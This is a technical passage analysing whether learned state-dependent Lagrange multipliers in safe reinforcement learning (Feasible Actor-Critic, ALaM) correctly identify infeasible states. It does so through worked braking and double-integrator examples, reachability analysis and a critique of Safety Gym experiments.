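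Yu and colleagues assume strict feasibility, which rules out this conflict, but they make no similar assumption about the multiplier network. Their proof finds a local saddle point over the weights of the two networks, where small changes to the multiplier weights no longer increase the Lagrangian. If the multiplier network could return only one constant value, the policy would need to satisfy the constraint only on average to reach such a point. The conclusion that the policy is safe from every state therefore requires a network that can vary each state's multiplier separately.

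Yu and colleagues confine the weights to a bounded set in their theorem, but in practice they clip the gradients instead. Clipping limits the size of each step but not how far the weights can move over many steps, so it does not bound the multipliers.

### Regression to a target

Zhang and colleagues designed the augmented Lagrangian multiplier network (ALaM) to reduce these oscillations. It adds a quadratic penalty to the policy's loss and changes how the multiplier network learns.

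To derive the penalty, they turn each constraint g(s) ≤ 0 into an equation g(s) + p(s) = 0 with a non-negative slack p(s), and add (ρ/2)·(g(s) + p(s))² to the Lagrangian. For a given policy, the best slack has a simple formula. Substituting it gives the policy loss

E[ −V(s) + λ(s)·m(s) + (ρ/2)·m(s)² ], where m(s) = max{g(s), −λ(s)/ρ}.

This loss weights a small increase in g(s) by max{λ(s) + ρ·g(s), 0}. When the violation grows, the weight increases immediately, before the multiplier changes. Once g(s) falls below −λ(s)/ρ, the weight is zero and the policy gains nothing from more slack. This limits the extra caution that an inflated multiplier can cause.

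In the one-step braking problem with s = 0.6, ordinary dual ascent with a step size of 5 gives λ the values 0, 3, 1, 1.5, 0.75 and 1.9, and λ keeps oscillating around the correct value of 1.2. With the quadratic penalty and ρ = 5, the first policy step brakes at 0.43 even though λ is still zero. λ then takes the values 0.86, 1.10 and 1.17, approaching 1.2 without overshooting.

After each policy step, the multiplier at every state should move to the dual target

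λ_target(s) = max{λ(s) + ρ·g(s), 0}.

This is the weight that the policy loss has just applied. A table could store the new value directly, but ALaM trains the network by regression, minimising the average squared difference between λ(s) and its target over states from the replay buffer. The implementation, SAC-ALaM, combines this with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that rewards some randomness in the policy. It takes five gradient steps on the multiplier network every 200 policy steps, at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, a tenth of the rate for the other networks. It estimates each constraint value by averaging over five actions sampled from the policy. The penalty factor ρ grows by 1 per cent at a time, to a maximum of 5.

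If the network matched every target exactly, the kernel would have no effect and ALaM would behave like a table, but a single gradient step doesn't achieve this. Where the target is positive, it differs from the current multiplier by ρ·g(s), so the first regression step equals a gradient ascent step multiplied by 2ρ and spreads to neighbouring states in the same way. Where the target is zero, the step depends on −λ(s) instead, so a satisfied state whose multiplier is already zero no longer lowers its neighbours' multipliers. This removes the cause of the permanent miss in the two-state example.

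Later steps can correct the spread if the target stays fixed. Suppose A's target is 1 above its current multiplier, B is already at its target, c is 0.5 and each regression step has size 0.1.

| Training of the multiplier network | Rise at A (target: 1) | Unwanted rise at B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 steps, target recalculated each time | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 5 steps, target fixed | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| 50 steps, target fixed | 0.96 | 0.04 |

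If training recalculates the targets from the current network after every step, the new targets include the unwanted rise at B, so training never corrects it. Zhang and colleagues give a formula that computes the target from the current network, but they don't say whether the target stays fixed over the five steps.

Even with a fixed target, regression is slow to learn different values for two neighbouring states. At each step, the difference between their errors shrinks in proportion to 1 − c and the sum in proportion to 1 + c. At c = 0.99, the sum shrinks about 200 times faster than the difference. This makes a sharp rise in λ at the edge of the feasible set the hardest feature for the network to fit.

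The limit that Zhang and colleagues use in their experiments makes gradient ascent especially prone to blur. They relax the theoretical limit on the cost value from zero to 0.1 by default. This lets multipliers fall, but only slowly, because a state's slack can be at most 0.1, while a violation can reach nearly 100. Under gradient ascent, an infeasible state with the largest violation would therefore cause a false alarm at an equally common feasible neighbour if c exceeded 0.001.

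To test the regression separately, Zhang and colleagues replaced it with gradient ascent and kept the rest of the algorithm. They ran both versions with five random seeds on tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, the maintained successor of Safety Gym, and plotted return and cost during training. The gradient-ascent version oscillated more and did worse than SAC-ALaM on both return and safety.

Because both versions include the quadratic penalty, the result supports the regression itself. Some of the difference could come from the size of the updates. At ρ = 5, the first regression step is ten times a plain gradient ascent step at the same learning rate, unless the optimiser rescales it, and Zhang and colleagues give no separate learning rate for the gradient ascent version. The curves also show how the policy performed, not how accurately the multipliers separate feasible from infeasible states. (The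 paper's heat maps, which compare multipliers around obstacles at different speeds, address that more directly.)

A second comparison changes both components at once, using a version of *Feasible Actor-Critic* built on the same soft actor-critic code. The older method fluctuated severely in Point Circle, where the agent must stay within a boundary, and in Swimmer Velocity, where it must stay below a speed limit. SAC-ALaM remained stable in both. Ma and colleagues had listed oscillation and sensitivity to the multiplier update as weaknesses of their method.

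### What the convergence theorem covers

The convergence proof of Zhang and colleagues assumes that the network can represent every target exactly, so it says nothing about the effects of the kernel. Its main step takes an optimal multiplier λ̂ and shows that

‖λₖ₊₁ − λ̂‖² ≤ ‖λₖ − λ̂‖² − ‖λₖ₊₁ − λₖ‖².

The norm measures distance over all states together. Since the starting distance is finite, the squared sizes of all the updates have a finite sum, so the updates shrink to zero. At an infeasible state they never fall below ρ·δ(s), which also explains why the theorem excludes problems where infeasible starting states have positive probability.

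The listed assumptions are that rewards and constraint values are bounded, continuous and suitably convex. These do not guarantee that λ̂ exists, even when every state is feasible. For example, a problem with effort a² and constraint value max{0.6 − a, 0}² meets all three assumptions, but no finite multiplier is optimal and λ diverges at a feasible state, as with the squared overshoot earlier.

Where λ̂ does exist, the theorem establishes weak convergence, which means that averages of λ over any fixed region of states converge, but the multiplier at an individual state may not. For example, the functions 1 + sin(k·x) converge weakly to 1 as k increases, because the peaks and troughs become narrower and cancel in every average. A threshold of 1.5 would still flag about a third of the states at every large k, and the flagged states would keep changing. Weak convergence therefore does not guarantee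 that a test on the size of λ(s) will eventually give a consistent result for each state.

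## Comparisons with feasible sets that are known independently

Measuring how often a trained multiplier network misclassifies states requires a feasible set obtained independently of the network. In small systems, a formula or a numerical solver can provide one. Ma and colleagues, Yu and colleagues, and Yang and colleagues all compared learned policies or safety value functions with such a set, but none of them scored λ(s) itself in these comparisons.

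### Computing the true set

The safest policy for the braking car is to brake fully at once, so a state is feasible if the car can stop within the distance available. The stopping distance must be calculated for the car as simulated, however. In the braking task of Yang and colleagues, the car loses at most 1 m/s per step of 0.1 s, so stopping from 10 m/s takes 5.5 m, while their formula for the boundary, d = v²/20, gives 5 m. A car 5.2 m from the obstacle is therefore feasible according to the formula but crashes in the simulation, and scoring by the formula would count a correct alarm there as false.

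Most systems have no such formula. The usual alternative is Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis, which computes V*(s), the lowest safety value that any policy can reach, on a grid of states. In discrete time, the program first sets V equal to h, the violation at that moment, at every grid point. It then repeatedly replaces V(s) by

max{h(s), minimum over actions of V(s′)}

until the values stop changing. States with V ≤ 0 are feasible.

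The same car, travelling at 2 m/s and 0.25 m from the obstacle, needs 0.3 m to stop. V starts at −0.25. One step of full braking takes the car to 0.05 m and 1 m/s, where h is −0.05, so the first sweep raises V to −0.05. The second sweep includes one more step, which puts the car 5 cm past the obstacle, and raises V to 0.05. A car at 10 m/s needs about ten sweeps. The next state often falls between grid points, so the program must interpolate, which blurs the computed boundary slightly.

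The computation this method requires grows exponentially with the number of state dimensions. At 100 points per dimension, the braking car needs 10,000 grid points, a four-dimensional system needs 100 million, and a six-dimensional system needs a trillion. The quadrotor task of Yu and colleagues has 12 dimensions, and two of their Safety Gym tasks have 76. Yang and colleagues cite techniques that update such sets at least ten times faster, but each added dimension multiplies the number of grid points by 100, so a tenfold speed-up does not offset even one more dimension.

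### What a score should report

If the braking grid of Ma and colleagues runs from 0 to 10 m and from 0 to 10 m/s, two thirds of its states are feasible. A detector that labels every state feasible is then correct for 67 per cent of them, even though it misses every infeasible state.

A fair score therefore gives false alarms as a share of the feasible states and misses as a share of the infeasible ones. A useful third measure is the overlap, which is the number of states that are both feasible and declared feasible, divided by the number that are either. The detector that declares every state feasible has no false alarms, misses 100 per cent of the infeasible states and has an overlap of 0.67.

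The two errors have different consequences. If training ignores safety in states flagged as infeasible, a false alarm can cause an avoidable crash. If the agent instead stays out of flagged states, a false alarm reduces reward. A lemma in *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) formalises this loss of reward by showing that optimising within a larger feasible region never gives a lower value than optimising within a smaller one it contains.

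The threshold also needs to be chosen before anyone looks at the true set, or the score should cover a range of thresholds. Otherwise the true set is used both to tune the detector and to test it.

### The braking experiment

For their braking task, Ma and colleagues had the formula for the true set and the grid of states that such a score requires. But the policy they ran from that grid was trained with one multiplier for all states, so there was no λ(s) to score. The June 2021 version of their paper contains no corresponding map for a multiplier network.

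A test of the detector needs starting states both inside and outside the feasible set. Adding a multiplier network to the same experiment would not have been enough, because all the training starts came from inside the set. The network would have been trained on infeasible states only if the policy strayed into them.

The constraint also needed a longer horizon than the ten prediction steps given in the appendix. The paper does not give the step length, but if it is 0.1 s, a car braking fully from 10 m/s covers 7.5 m in ten steps and is still moving at 5 m/s. A car that starts 8 m from the obstacle can satisfy the constraint at all ten steps and crash shortly afterwards. Even a perfect detector for the ten-step constraint would miss this crash. The short horizon may explain part of the poor match that the paper attributes to averaging.

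Yang and colleagues saw this effect in their own braking task. They used model predictive control, which plans a few steps ahead, carries out the first action and then plans again. With a short horizon, the controller could find an admissible plan even from some states beyond the true boundary. But it braked too late, so the region from which it actually avoided a crash was smaller than the true set. With a ten-step horizon, both regions nearly matched the true set. Their car brakes twice as hard as the one in *Feasible Actor-Critic*, so ten steps are just enough for it to stop from 10 m/s.

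### The double integrator

Yu and colleagues made the closest comparison with a known set. Their system is a double integrator, a point on a line with position x₁ and velocity x₂, which the controller can accelerate by at most 0.5 in either direction. Both x₁ and x₂ must stay between −5 and 5. Full braking from velocity x₂ takes a distance of x₂², so a point moving right is feasible if x₁ + x₂² ≤ 5, and a point moving left is feasible if x₁ − x₂² ≥ −5. Under these conditions, 42 per cent of the permitted square is feasible.

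The paper computes the true set numerically with a standard toolbox for Hamilton-Jacobi problems, plots it with the set its algorithm learned, and reports that the two match closely. It also plots the sets found by two predictive controllers. One is close to the true set, with some discretisation error. The other controller used a control barrier function (a hand-designed measure of danger, much like a safety index) and found a smaller set. The paper does not quantify false alarms, misses or overlap for any of these sets, so the plot is the only evidence for the comparison.

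The learned set in that figure comes from the safety value function, and the experiment tests whether a neural network can learn that function well enough to recover the largest feasible set. The multiplier network contributes only indirectly, by training the policy. If λ(s) were 1,000 in every state, the policy would put safety far ahead of reward everywhere, and the safety value function could still recover the right set, even though no threshold on λ(s) could separate feasible states from infeasible ones.

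The task also makes it easy to distinguish feasible from infeasible states by their multipliers. Its objective is built from ‖s‖² + a², which the paper presents as a reward but only makes sense as a cost. Minimising it pulls the point towards the centre of the square, so the actions that improve the objective are mostly also the safe ones. If the reward drew the agent towards the boundary instead, feasible states would have larger multipliers and would be harder to tell from infeasible ones.

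A close match is somewhat surprising, because the critic learns a discounted safety value, which makes states look safer than they are. With steps of 0.1 s and γ = 0.99, a perfectly trained critic would place the boundary for a point moving at speed 2 at about x₁ = 1.5 instead of 1. The paper doesn't give the step length or γ for this experiment, and a shorter step or a γ closer to 1 would shrink the gap.

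In *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained a value network for a double integrator and found that its feasible region was larger than the true one, so it missed some infeasible states. They attribute such failures to the network's approximation errors. Further training on counterexamples made the region valid.

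For the quadrotor, Yu and colleagues had no true feasible set to compare their results with. They plotted slices of the learned safety value over horizontal and vertical position, for vertical speeds of −1, 0 and 1, with horizontal speed and pitch set to zero. The slices sensibly classify a drone as infeasible when it is near a height limit and moving towards it, but they too come from the safety value function.

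### Other work that might contain a score

Yang and colleagues run an episode from every state to map the region that a policy keeps safe, but their training method has no multiplier to compare with that region. The method uses a feasibility function, such as the safety value, to divide the states into two groups. It maximises reward inside the feasible region and minimises the feasibility function outside it. The method comes from *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, whose convergence results also concern a feasibility function and a reward value function.

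*Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trains a multiplier network and a model of how a safety index changes from one step to the next. A comparison of its multipliers with the physical feasible set would be hard to interpret, because a poor index can cause false alarms even when the multipliers are right.

*FAWAC* (2024), a paper on learning from recorded data, repeats *Feasible Actor-Critic*'s interpretation of zero and finite multipliers. It then offers a way to avoid learning the multipliers by setting them to a fixed positive number where the cost value reaches its limit and to zero elsewhere. Multipliers set this way contain no information beyond the cost value under the current policy, so scoring them would amount to scoring the cost critic.

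Thus, no established result compares a learned multiplier with an independently known feasible set by counting false alarms and misses or measuring overlap. It is unclear whether another paper from 2025 or 2026 does so.

### The error to expect in the braking task

Without a measured score, the braking task at least allows an estimate. After N updates with step size β, the multiplier of an infeasible state is at least β·N·δ, where δ is again v²/10 − d metres, so it has certainly passed the threshold if

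δ > T/(β·N).

The detector can therefore miss only infeasible states within T/(β·N) metres of the boundary. For T = 10, β = 0.001 and N = 100,000, this distance is 0.1 m. On the grid from 0 to 10 m and 0 to 10 m/s, that strip contains 2.8 per cent of the infeasible states. N is the number of updates to a single state's multiplier, so if each update is to one of the 10,000 states, chosen at random, training needs about a billion updates in total.

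The false alarms depend on the objective. For example, the simplified car minimises a². To stop within d metres it needs a = v²/(2d), so its effort a² is v⁴/(4d²). As the available distance shrinks, the effort rises at v⁴/(2d³) per metre, which is the multiplier λ*(s).

On the boundary, where d = v²/10, the multiplier is 500/v², which is 5 at 10 m/s, 20 at 5 m/s and 500 at 1 m/s. Slow cars have the largest multipliers because they stop within centimetres, so an extra metre makes a large difference to them. A threshold of 10 is above the boundary value for cars at 10 m/s, but it raises false alarms for cars below about 7 m/s that are close to the boundary.

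The following scores assume a table of multipliers, an exact policy step and exact constraint values, with the same β and N as before.

| Rule for declaring a state infeasible | False alarms | Misses | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ(s) above 10 | 5% | 0.3% | 0.95 |
| λ(s) above 500 | 0% | 79% | 0.72 |
| Latest increment divided by β above 0.1 m | 0.5% | 2% | 0.98 |
| Never | 0% | 100% | 0.67 |

With a threshold of 10, the miss rate is well below the limit of 2.8 per cent because the car overshoots by more than δ while its multiplier is still small. A threshold of 500 removes the false alarms on this grid but misses most infeasible states, because the strip is now 5 m wide. Narrowing it to 0.1 m again would take 5 million updates per state. The growth test does best here, although it depends on measuring the violation to within a few centimetres.

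These numbers change with the objective. The braking rewards in *Feasible Actor-Critic* and the tutorial add up the squared deceleration over time, so a longer stop is penalized more. For a constant deceleration, the multiplier on the boundary is then 50/v. A threshold of 50 gives no false alarms on the grid and leaves a strip of possible misses 0.5 m wide.

A trained network would probably do worse than the table. In the earlier example with a kernel 2 m wide, the blur alone caused false alarms up to 0.87 m inside the feasible set. With steps of 0.1 s and γ = 0.99, the discounted safety value is negative at about 5 per cent of the infeasible states on this grid, so the detector misses them however long training lasts. In the braking task, both effects are larger than the 0.1 m error from stopping after 100,000 updates.

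### Partial checks in larger systems

Where a grid requires too much computation, one can often still prove that some states are feasible. In a deterministic system, one successful episode proves that its starting state is feasible, provided the episode runs until the danger has passed. A failed episode doesn't prove that its starting state is infeasible, because another policy might have succeeded. Running a good policy from many states can therefore reveal false alarms but not misses.

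In the quadrotor task, some states are known from physics alone to be feasible or infeasible. A drone at rest and level within the height limits of 0.5 and 1.5 can hover, so its state is feasible. Yu and colleagues start their evaluation episodes from four such states. A drone outside the limits already violates the constraint, so its state is infeasible under every policy. Starting heights in training are drawn uniformly from 0.25 to 1.75, so a third of the training starts are infeasible.

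The multiplier network should output high values for that third and low ones for the hovering drones. This would be a weak test, because a detector could pass it using only height. A better test is a drone that is still inside the limits but rising too fast. If heights are in metres, a level drone rising at 1 m/s climbs another 5 cm even with its rotors off, so it is infeasible at any height above 1.45 m.

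Formal verification can prove feasibility for a whole region at once. In the verification paper introduced above, a solver checks that every state in a value network's region satisfies the constraint and that the policy leads from each of these states to another state in the region. If both hold, every state in the region is feasible, and a multiplier above the threshold there is a proven false alarm. A low multiplier outside the region may or may not be a miss, because the region may be smaller than the largest feasible set.

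Verification is also slow. Verifying a fairly small value network for a four-dimensional system could take more than two hours before the researchers sped it up. They then produced verified value functions for all nine tasks in their benchmark, Cersyve-9. The tasks have two to six state dimensions. A multiplier network could be trained on the same tasks, with the same dynamics and constraints, to count its false alarms inside the verified regions.

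## What multiplier networks showed in simulated robots

The true feasible set is unknown for most simulated robots, so researchers have judged trained multipliers mainly by whether their values look plausible. Ma and colleagues examined the multipliers in two Safety Gym episodes, and Zhang and colleagues mapped them across positions and speeds.

### Two episodes in Safety Gym

Ma and colleagues chose one episode of Point-Button and one of Car-Goal, in which a simulated car drives to a goal among obstacles. They show three frames from each episode, with the estimated cost value and the multiplier printed on each frame, and count any multiplier above 2 as infinite.

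In the first Point-Button frame, moving blocks are in the robot's way. The multiplier is well above 2, and the robot turns and waits. Once the blocks move away, the multiplier drops quickly to a finite value, and the robot drives around some static obstacles. In the third frame, the robot is near its destination and the multiplier is zero. The Car-Goal episode starts with a finite multiplier while the car steers towards a part of the arena with fewer obstacles. In the other two frames, the car drives straight, and Ma and colleagues label it as inside the feasible set.

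These frames show that a trained network's multipliers can vary within an episode in a sensible order. They can't be used to estimate the rate of false alarms or misses, because the authors selected six frames from episodes of up to 1,000 steps each. A function that depended only on distance to the nearest obstacle might produce much the same sequence.

The robot's caution is not independent evidence that the state was infeasible. During training, the multiplier λ(s) sets how heavily the policy loss weights cost at s. Where λ(s) is large, training pushes the policy towards low-cost actions such as waiting, even if s is feasible.

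In the first frame of each episode, the estimated cost value was above the limit, so the current policy appeared to violate the constraint. The multiplier exceeded 2 only in Point-Button. Ma and colleagues conclude that a better policy could make the Car-Goal state feasible but not the Point-Button state, which is the distinction the detector is meant to identify. They did not try a better policy from either state.

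They also argue that the multiplier is more reliable than the cost value, because reinforcement learning estimates values poorly. For example, the cost value was not exactly 10 in the frames they place on the boundary. But the multiplier network learns from the same cost critic, so a consistent error in the critic distorts λ(s) too.

The policies trained with a multiplier network were much safer than those trained with a single multiplier. In 100 test episodes, *Feasible Actor-Critic* broke the limit 3 times in Point-Button and 8 times in Car-Goal, compared with 47 to 69 times for the two single-multiplier methods. It also collected less reward than any other method tested. The safety results support using λ(s) as a training penalty, but a policy can also become safe because the penalties are too large in many feasible states.

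A plot of cost values during training comes closer to testing the detector. Most states in the batch had costs below the limit, and Ma and colleagues explain the rest by saying that some infeasible states are inevitable. If so, the multipliers of the remaining states should be above 2, but the paper does not report them.

### Was the waiting robot in an infeasible state?

With the discount factor of 0.99, ten consecutive dangerous steps starting now stay just within the limit of 10, while eleven total 10.5. The waiting robot was therefore in an infeasible state only if every policy led to at least eleven more dangerous steps. If the danger began 50 steps later, it would take 18 dangerous steps to exceed the limit.

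When the system is deterministic, the robot's escape provides a check. Let C*(s) be the lowest cost value that any policy can reach from s. If an action costs c and leads to s′, then

C*(s) ≤ c + 0.99·C*(s′),

because the robot could take that action and then behave as safely as possible. Suppose that s is infeasible, so C*(s) > 10, and that the step is not dangerous, so c = 0. Then C*(s′) is above 10/0.99, or about 10.1, and s′ is infeasible too.

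A robot that starts in the infeasible set therefore cannot leave it by taking safe steps, and each safe step brings the unavoidable danger closer. After 100 safe steps, C* would be above 27, which means at least 32 dangerous steps are still to come. After 230 safe steps, C* would have to exceed 100, its maximum, so a robot that stays safe for that long cannot have started in an infeasible state.

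Ma and colleagues label the second Point-Button frame as feasible. If they are right, either the robot took at least one dangerous step between the two frames, or the first state was also feasible and its multiplier was a false alarm. The robot must take at least eleven dangerous steps to get from an infeasible state to one where it can avoid all further danger.

It may well have taken them, since the trained policy in Point-Button spent an average of 6.4 per cent of its steps in danger, or about 64 steps in a full episode, and some of these could have come while the blocks were passing. A list of the costs between the frames would help settle this, but the paper does not include one. A similar list could confirm the label of the first Car-Goal frame, because that state was feasible if at most ten dangerous steps followed it.

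The earlier bound on multipliers in Point-Button leads to a similar conclusion. For a feasible state, the bound exceeds 2 only when the wait itself involves about ten dangerous steps, so a correct multiplier above 2 would mean that the robot faced that much danger even if it waited.

If the blocks move unpredictably, the inequality for C* holds only on average, and a robot could leave the infeasible set by luck. The multiplier would also be unreliable if the sensors detected a block's position but not its direction.

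### Multipliers at different speeds

Zhang and colleagues compared their augmented Lagrangian network with a version of the older network trained by gradient ascent. For each network, they drew heat maps of λ over the robot's position at several velocities. These maps cover far more states than a few frames do, including states that the policy would normally avoid.

In the Goal task, the new network gave distinctly higher multipliers to hazardous areas than to safe ones. The multipliers around obstacles increased with the robot's speed, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the longer braking distance. The older network separated the areas poorly, and at high speed its multipliers were high almost everywhere.

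In the Circle task, the robot earns reward by moving fast around a circle without leaving a bounded region. When the robot was at rest, the new network's map of multipliers was symmetric. When the robot moved east, the high multipliers shifted to the right and were largest at the lower right. The older network's multipliers did not shift with the direction of motion.

The shift with speed is the best evidence in the maps that λ reflects more than distance. A uniformly high map may still be right in some states. Doubling the speed quadruples the length of the strip from which a robot cannot stop in time, so at a high enough speed, many positions in a crowded arena could be infeasible. Judging the two networks at such speeds would require knowing the actual strip, which depends on how hard the robot can brake and whether it can steer around the obstacle.

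Comparing multipliers on the two sides of an obstacle would provide another check. A fast robot approaching an obstacle may be too close to avoid it, while one that has just left it and is moving away is in no danger. If braking distance explains the higher multipliers, they should rise only on the side the robot approaches, whereas they should rise on both sides if the network simply spreads high values to neighbouring states. Zhang and colleagues describe an increase in the surrounding areas but don't distinguish between the sides.

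They also point out that the agent rarely reached the highest speeds in training, and treat the plausible map as a sign that the network generalises well. But because the agent rarely reached those speeds, few updates corrected the multipliers there. Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026) describe a related problem with learned feasibility functions in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*. As a policy becomes safer, it produces fewer samples that violate the constraint, so the estimate of which states are feasible gets worse. This resembles the forgetting described earlier for multiplier networks.

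In the Circle task, the new network gave higher multipliers to a robot moving east at the lower right than at the upper right. Feasibility cannot explain this part of the pattern if the boundary and the robot's dynamics are the same above and below the centre of the circle. Any manoeuvre that saves the robot in one of these states would then have a mirror image that saves it in the other, so both states are feasible or both are infeasible.

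Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the robot's counter-clockwise path around the circle. The robot keeps moving east at the lower right but slows down at the upper right. This is a good explanation of the risk under the trained policy. The difference could also reflect the reward the robot would lose by braking at the lower right, where it is moving in the right direction. Neither explanation shows that the lower right has more infeasible states.

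Large multipliers at feasible states also appear outside simulation. *BEE* (2026), a paper on training physical robots with corrections to their actions, uses a state-dependent multiplier to keep the policy close to the corrected action. The multiplier stays near zero where the policy already matches the correction and is large where the constraint is active. Violations never stop, because new corrections keep adding states where the policy differs from the correction. A large multiplier here indicates that the policy still needs training at that state, and nothing suggests that the constraint is impossible to satisfy there.

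### Why multipliers fall inside obstacles

In the Goal maps, the multipliers inside the obstacles decrease as the robot's speed rises, which a yes-or-no reading cannot explain. Zhang and colleagues attribute the decrease to faster robots leaving the obstacle sooner.

Every step in violation counts as 1 against a default limit of 0.1, so a robot already inside an obstacle exceeds the limit whatever it does next. Its state is infeasible at every speed, with a minimal violation of at least 0.9. A detector that only classified states as feasible or infeasible would give the same answer everywhere inside every obstacle on every map.

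The speed changes how large the violation is. If the robot needs k steps to get out and then stays safe, its cost value is 100·(1 − 0.99ᵏ). The table shows this value for a few states and whether it satisfies each of two limits, the one used by Zhang and colleagues and the earlier limit of 10.

| Best the robot can do | Lowest cost value | Feasible with limit 0.1? | Feasible with limit 10? |
|---|---|---|---|
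| Inside an obstacle, leaves after 20 dangerous steps | 18.2 | No | No |
| Inside an obstacle, leaves after 5 dangerous steps | 4.9 | No | Yes |
| Outside, enters in 10 steps and crosses in 3 | 2.7 | No | Yes |
| Outside, one dangerous step 230 steps from now | 0.099 | Yes | Yes |

With exact updates and a step size of 5, the largest that Zhang and colleagues allow, the multiplier in the first row would grow by at least 90 per update and the one in the second row by at least 24. Both would diverge, the first nearly four times as fast. The network takes only small steps towards its targets and training eventually stops, so a heat map shows how large each multiplier has grown by then. Inside the obstacles, where the constraint is already violated, λ reflects how severe the violation is.

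"Severity" here means time spent in danger, because the cost counts steps and does not measure the force of an impact. A robot that moves quickly through an obstacle therefore gets a lower multiplier than one that moves slowly out of it, although the fast collision would be worse if the obstacle were solid.

This grading is useful for a policy that has to limit the damage, but it makes a threshold harder to choose. If the threshold lies between the multipliers of the slow and the fast robot, the detector classifies the fast robot's state as feasible while the robot is inside an obstacle. A detector would be most valuable for states like the one in the third row, because the robot has not yet entered the obstacle. That state may have an even lower multiplier, possibly close to that of a nearby feasible state whose constraint is active.

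The table also shows why the two sets of Safety Gym results are hard to compare. With the limit of 0.1, a state is infeasible if a dangerous step is unavoidable within the next 229 steps, which is close to the everyday meaning of an unavoidable collision. The limit of 10 is far more lenient, so perfect detectors for the two limits would disagree about the second and third rows.

### The claim of good calibration

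Zhang and colleagues call their multipliers well calibrated. In statistics, a forecast is well calibrated if events forecast with a probability of 70 per cent happen about 70 per cent of the time. A multiplier is not a probability, so checking it this way requires a conversion. For example, one could group states by the size of λ and find the share of each group that is infeasible.

The paper has no such curve, other calibration score or comparison with a known feasible set. The claim rests on the heat maps, which support a weaker statement, that the new network's multipliers vary with position and velocity in a physically sensible way, much more so than the older network's.

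A partial check would take fairly little work. The researchers could run the trained policy in the simulator from each point on the maps, record the discounted cost, and compare it with the multiplier. This would show whether λ ranks states correctly by risk under that policy, but not which failures another policy could have prevented. That distinction could change whether many states in the lower-right part of the Circle task are judged infeasible, because the robot's own driving style seems to create the risk there.

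### Tests of the learned safety index

*Joint Synthesis* contains more systematic tests, but of the safety index rather than the multipliers. Once training had adjusted the index, the agents in Safety Gym almost never broke the condition that a low index stays low and a high one falls. In the states where the policy satisfied this condition, a suitable action clearly existed.

That doesn't settle whether the states where the policy failed were infeasible, so Ma and colleagues also searched for infeasible states directly. They built a small environment with a goal, a circular hazard of radius 0.5 and a point robot that could turn and accelerate. They divided the states and actions into fine steps, tried every action in every state, and marked a state as infeasible if no action met the condition.

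They then plotted these states and the states the agent had visited by distance to the hazard and the rate at which that distance changed. The two groups hardly overlapped for any of three ranges of starting positions. Different states can share the same distance and rate, so the plot can exaggerate the overlap but not hide it. The result is therefore good evidence, within the resolution of the grid, that nearly all the visited states were feasible for the trained index.

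Ma and colleagues also simulated 100 runs with each of five indices in this environment.

| Safety index | Runs that entered the hazard | Runs that met an infeasible state |
|---|---|---|
| Distance only | 100% | 100% |
| Hand-tuned | 0% | 30% |
| Starting index, before training | 0% | 15% |
| Trained | 0% | 1% |
| Verified in earlier work | 0% | 0% |

The difference between the last two rows is a single run and could easily be chance. The results for the hand-tuned index are more informative about detection, because in 30 runs the robot reached a state where no action satisfied the condition but never entered the hazard. A perfect detector of such states would have raised an alarm in all 30 runs, and every alarm would have been false as a collision warning.

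The multipliers served as weights in training and were not used to find these infeasible states. Each state in a batch contributes an update to the index's parameters in the direction that reduces that state's violation, and λ(s) weights the update. The good final index is therefore indirect evidence that the multipliers were large in at least some of the states where the condition failed.

Directing training to violations does not require multipliers that separate infeasible states from those where the policy needs more practice. A weight of 1 wherever the policy violates the condition and 0 elsewhere would also direct training there. The paper's loss for the index, the average positive violation, amounts to this rule and needs no multiplier. By the lemma described earlier, the two approaches have the same best index under ideal conditions, but Ma and colleagues do not compare them in an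 experiment, so it is unclear what the multiplier network contributes.

The researchers could have used their exhaustive search to test the detector itself. The search labels each state as feasible or infeasible for the one-step condition, which is what λ(s) should reveal in this method. The hand-tuned index would suit this test better than the trained one because the robot meets both kinds of state under it. The researchers could have trained a multiplier network with that index held fixed, then counted the network's false alarms and misses against the labels.

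They compared the index with the set of positions from which the robot could avoid the hazard, which they computed for three headings using Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis. The hand-tuned index was low in some states from which the robot was bound to enter the hazard. The trained index was low only in safe states, but not in all of them. Used as a detector, it would have no misses at these three headings but some false alarms.

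Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Synthesize Efficient Safety Certificates for Learning-Based Safe Control using Magnitude Regularization*, tried to reduce such false alarms by penalizing large index parameters. They tested this on a task in which one aircraft has to avoid another, and compared the learned unsafe sets with a numerical solution. Both the original method and the new one covered the entire true unsafe set, but the new one included fewer of the safe states around it. A hand-tuned index missed part of the unsafe set.

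The comparison is a plot without error rates, and the multiplier network again served only to train the policy and the index. In four Safety Gym tasks, the less cautious index allowed returns 8 to 61 per cent higher than those of the best earlier method without violations. (The paper prints 10.2 per cent for the smallest gain, but the returns beside it give 8.1.)

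## Multipliers compared with learned safety values

Ma and colleagues' algorithm already learns a cost value for every state, which is a simpler signal than the multiplier, but they reject it as a detector for two reasons. First, a cost value above the limit shows that the current policy violates the constraint, but a better policy might not. (In Yang and colleagues' terms, the policy is infeasible in that state, but the state itself may be feasible.) Second, values near the limit are too inaccurate to show whether the constraint is active. Both objections concern the current policy's cost value. A critic can instead learn the value that the safest policy would achieve, which is direct evidence of whether the state is feasible.

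### What the multiplier adds to the estimate

Each update adds β times the estimated violation to λ(s), so random errors in the estimates partly cancel. Suppose a state's cost value is 10.2, the limit is 10, and each estimate has an independent error with standard deviation 1. A single estimate falls below the limit 42 per cent of the time. The sum of 400 estimated violations has a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 20, so it is negative about once in 30,000 cases.

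But successive errors are unlikely to be independent. In *Feasible Actor-Critic*, the critic learns from a target network that moves 0.5 per cent of the way towards the current critic at each gradient step, so an error could plausibly last about 200 steps. In the Safety Gym tasks, the multiplier network updates every 12 steps. At these rates, 400 updates span 4,800 steps and contain only about 24 independent errors, and the sum is negative about one time in six.

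Accumulation does not remove a critic's bias, so the bias still distorts the multiplier as described earlier. Averaging the cost estimates over the same 400 updates would cancel as much noise and leave the same bias. The designer could then compare the average with the known limit of 10.

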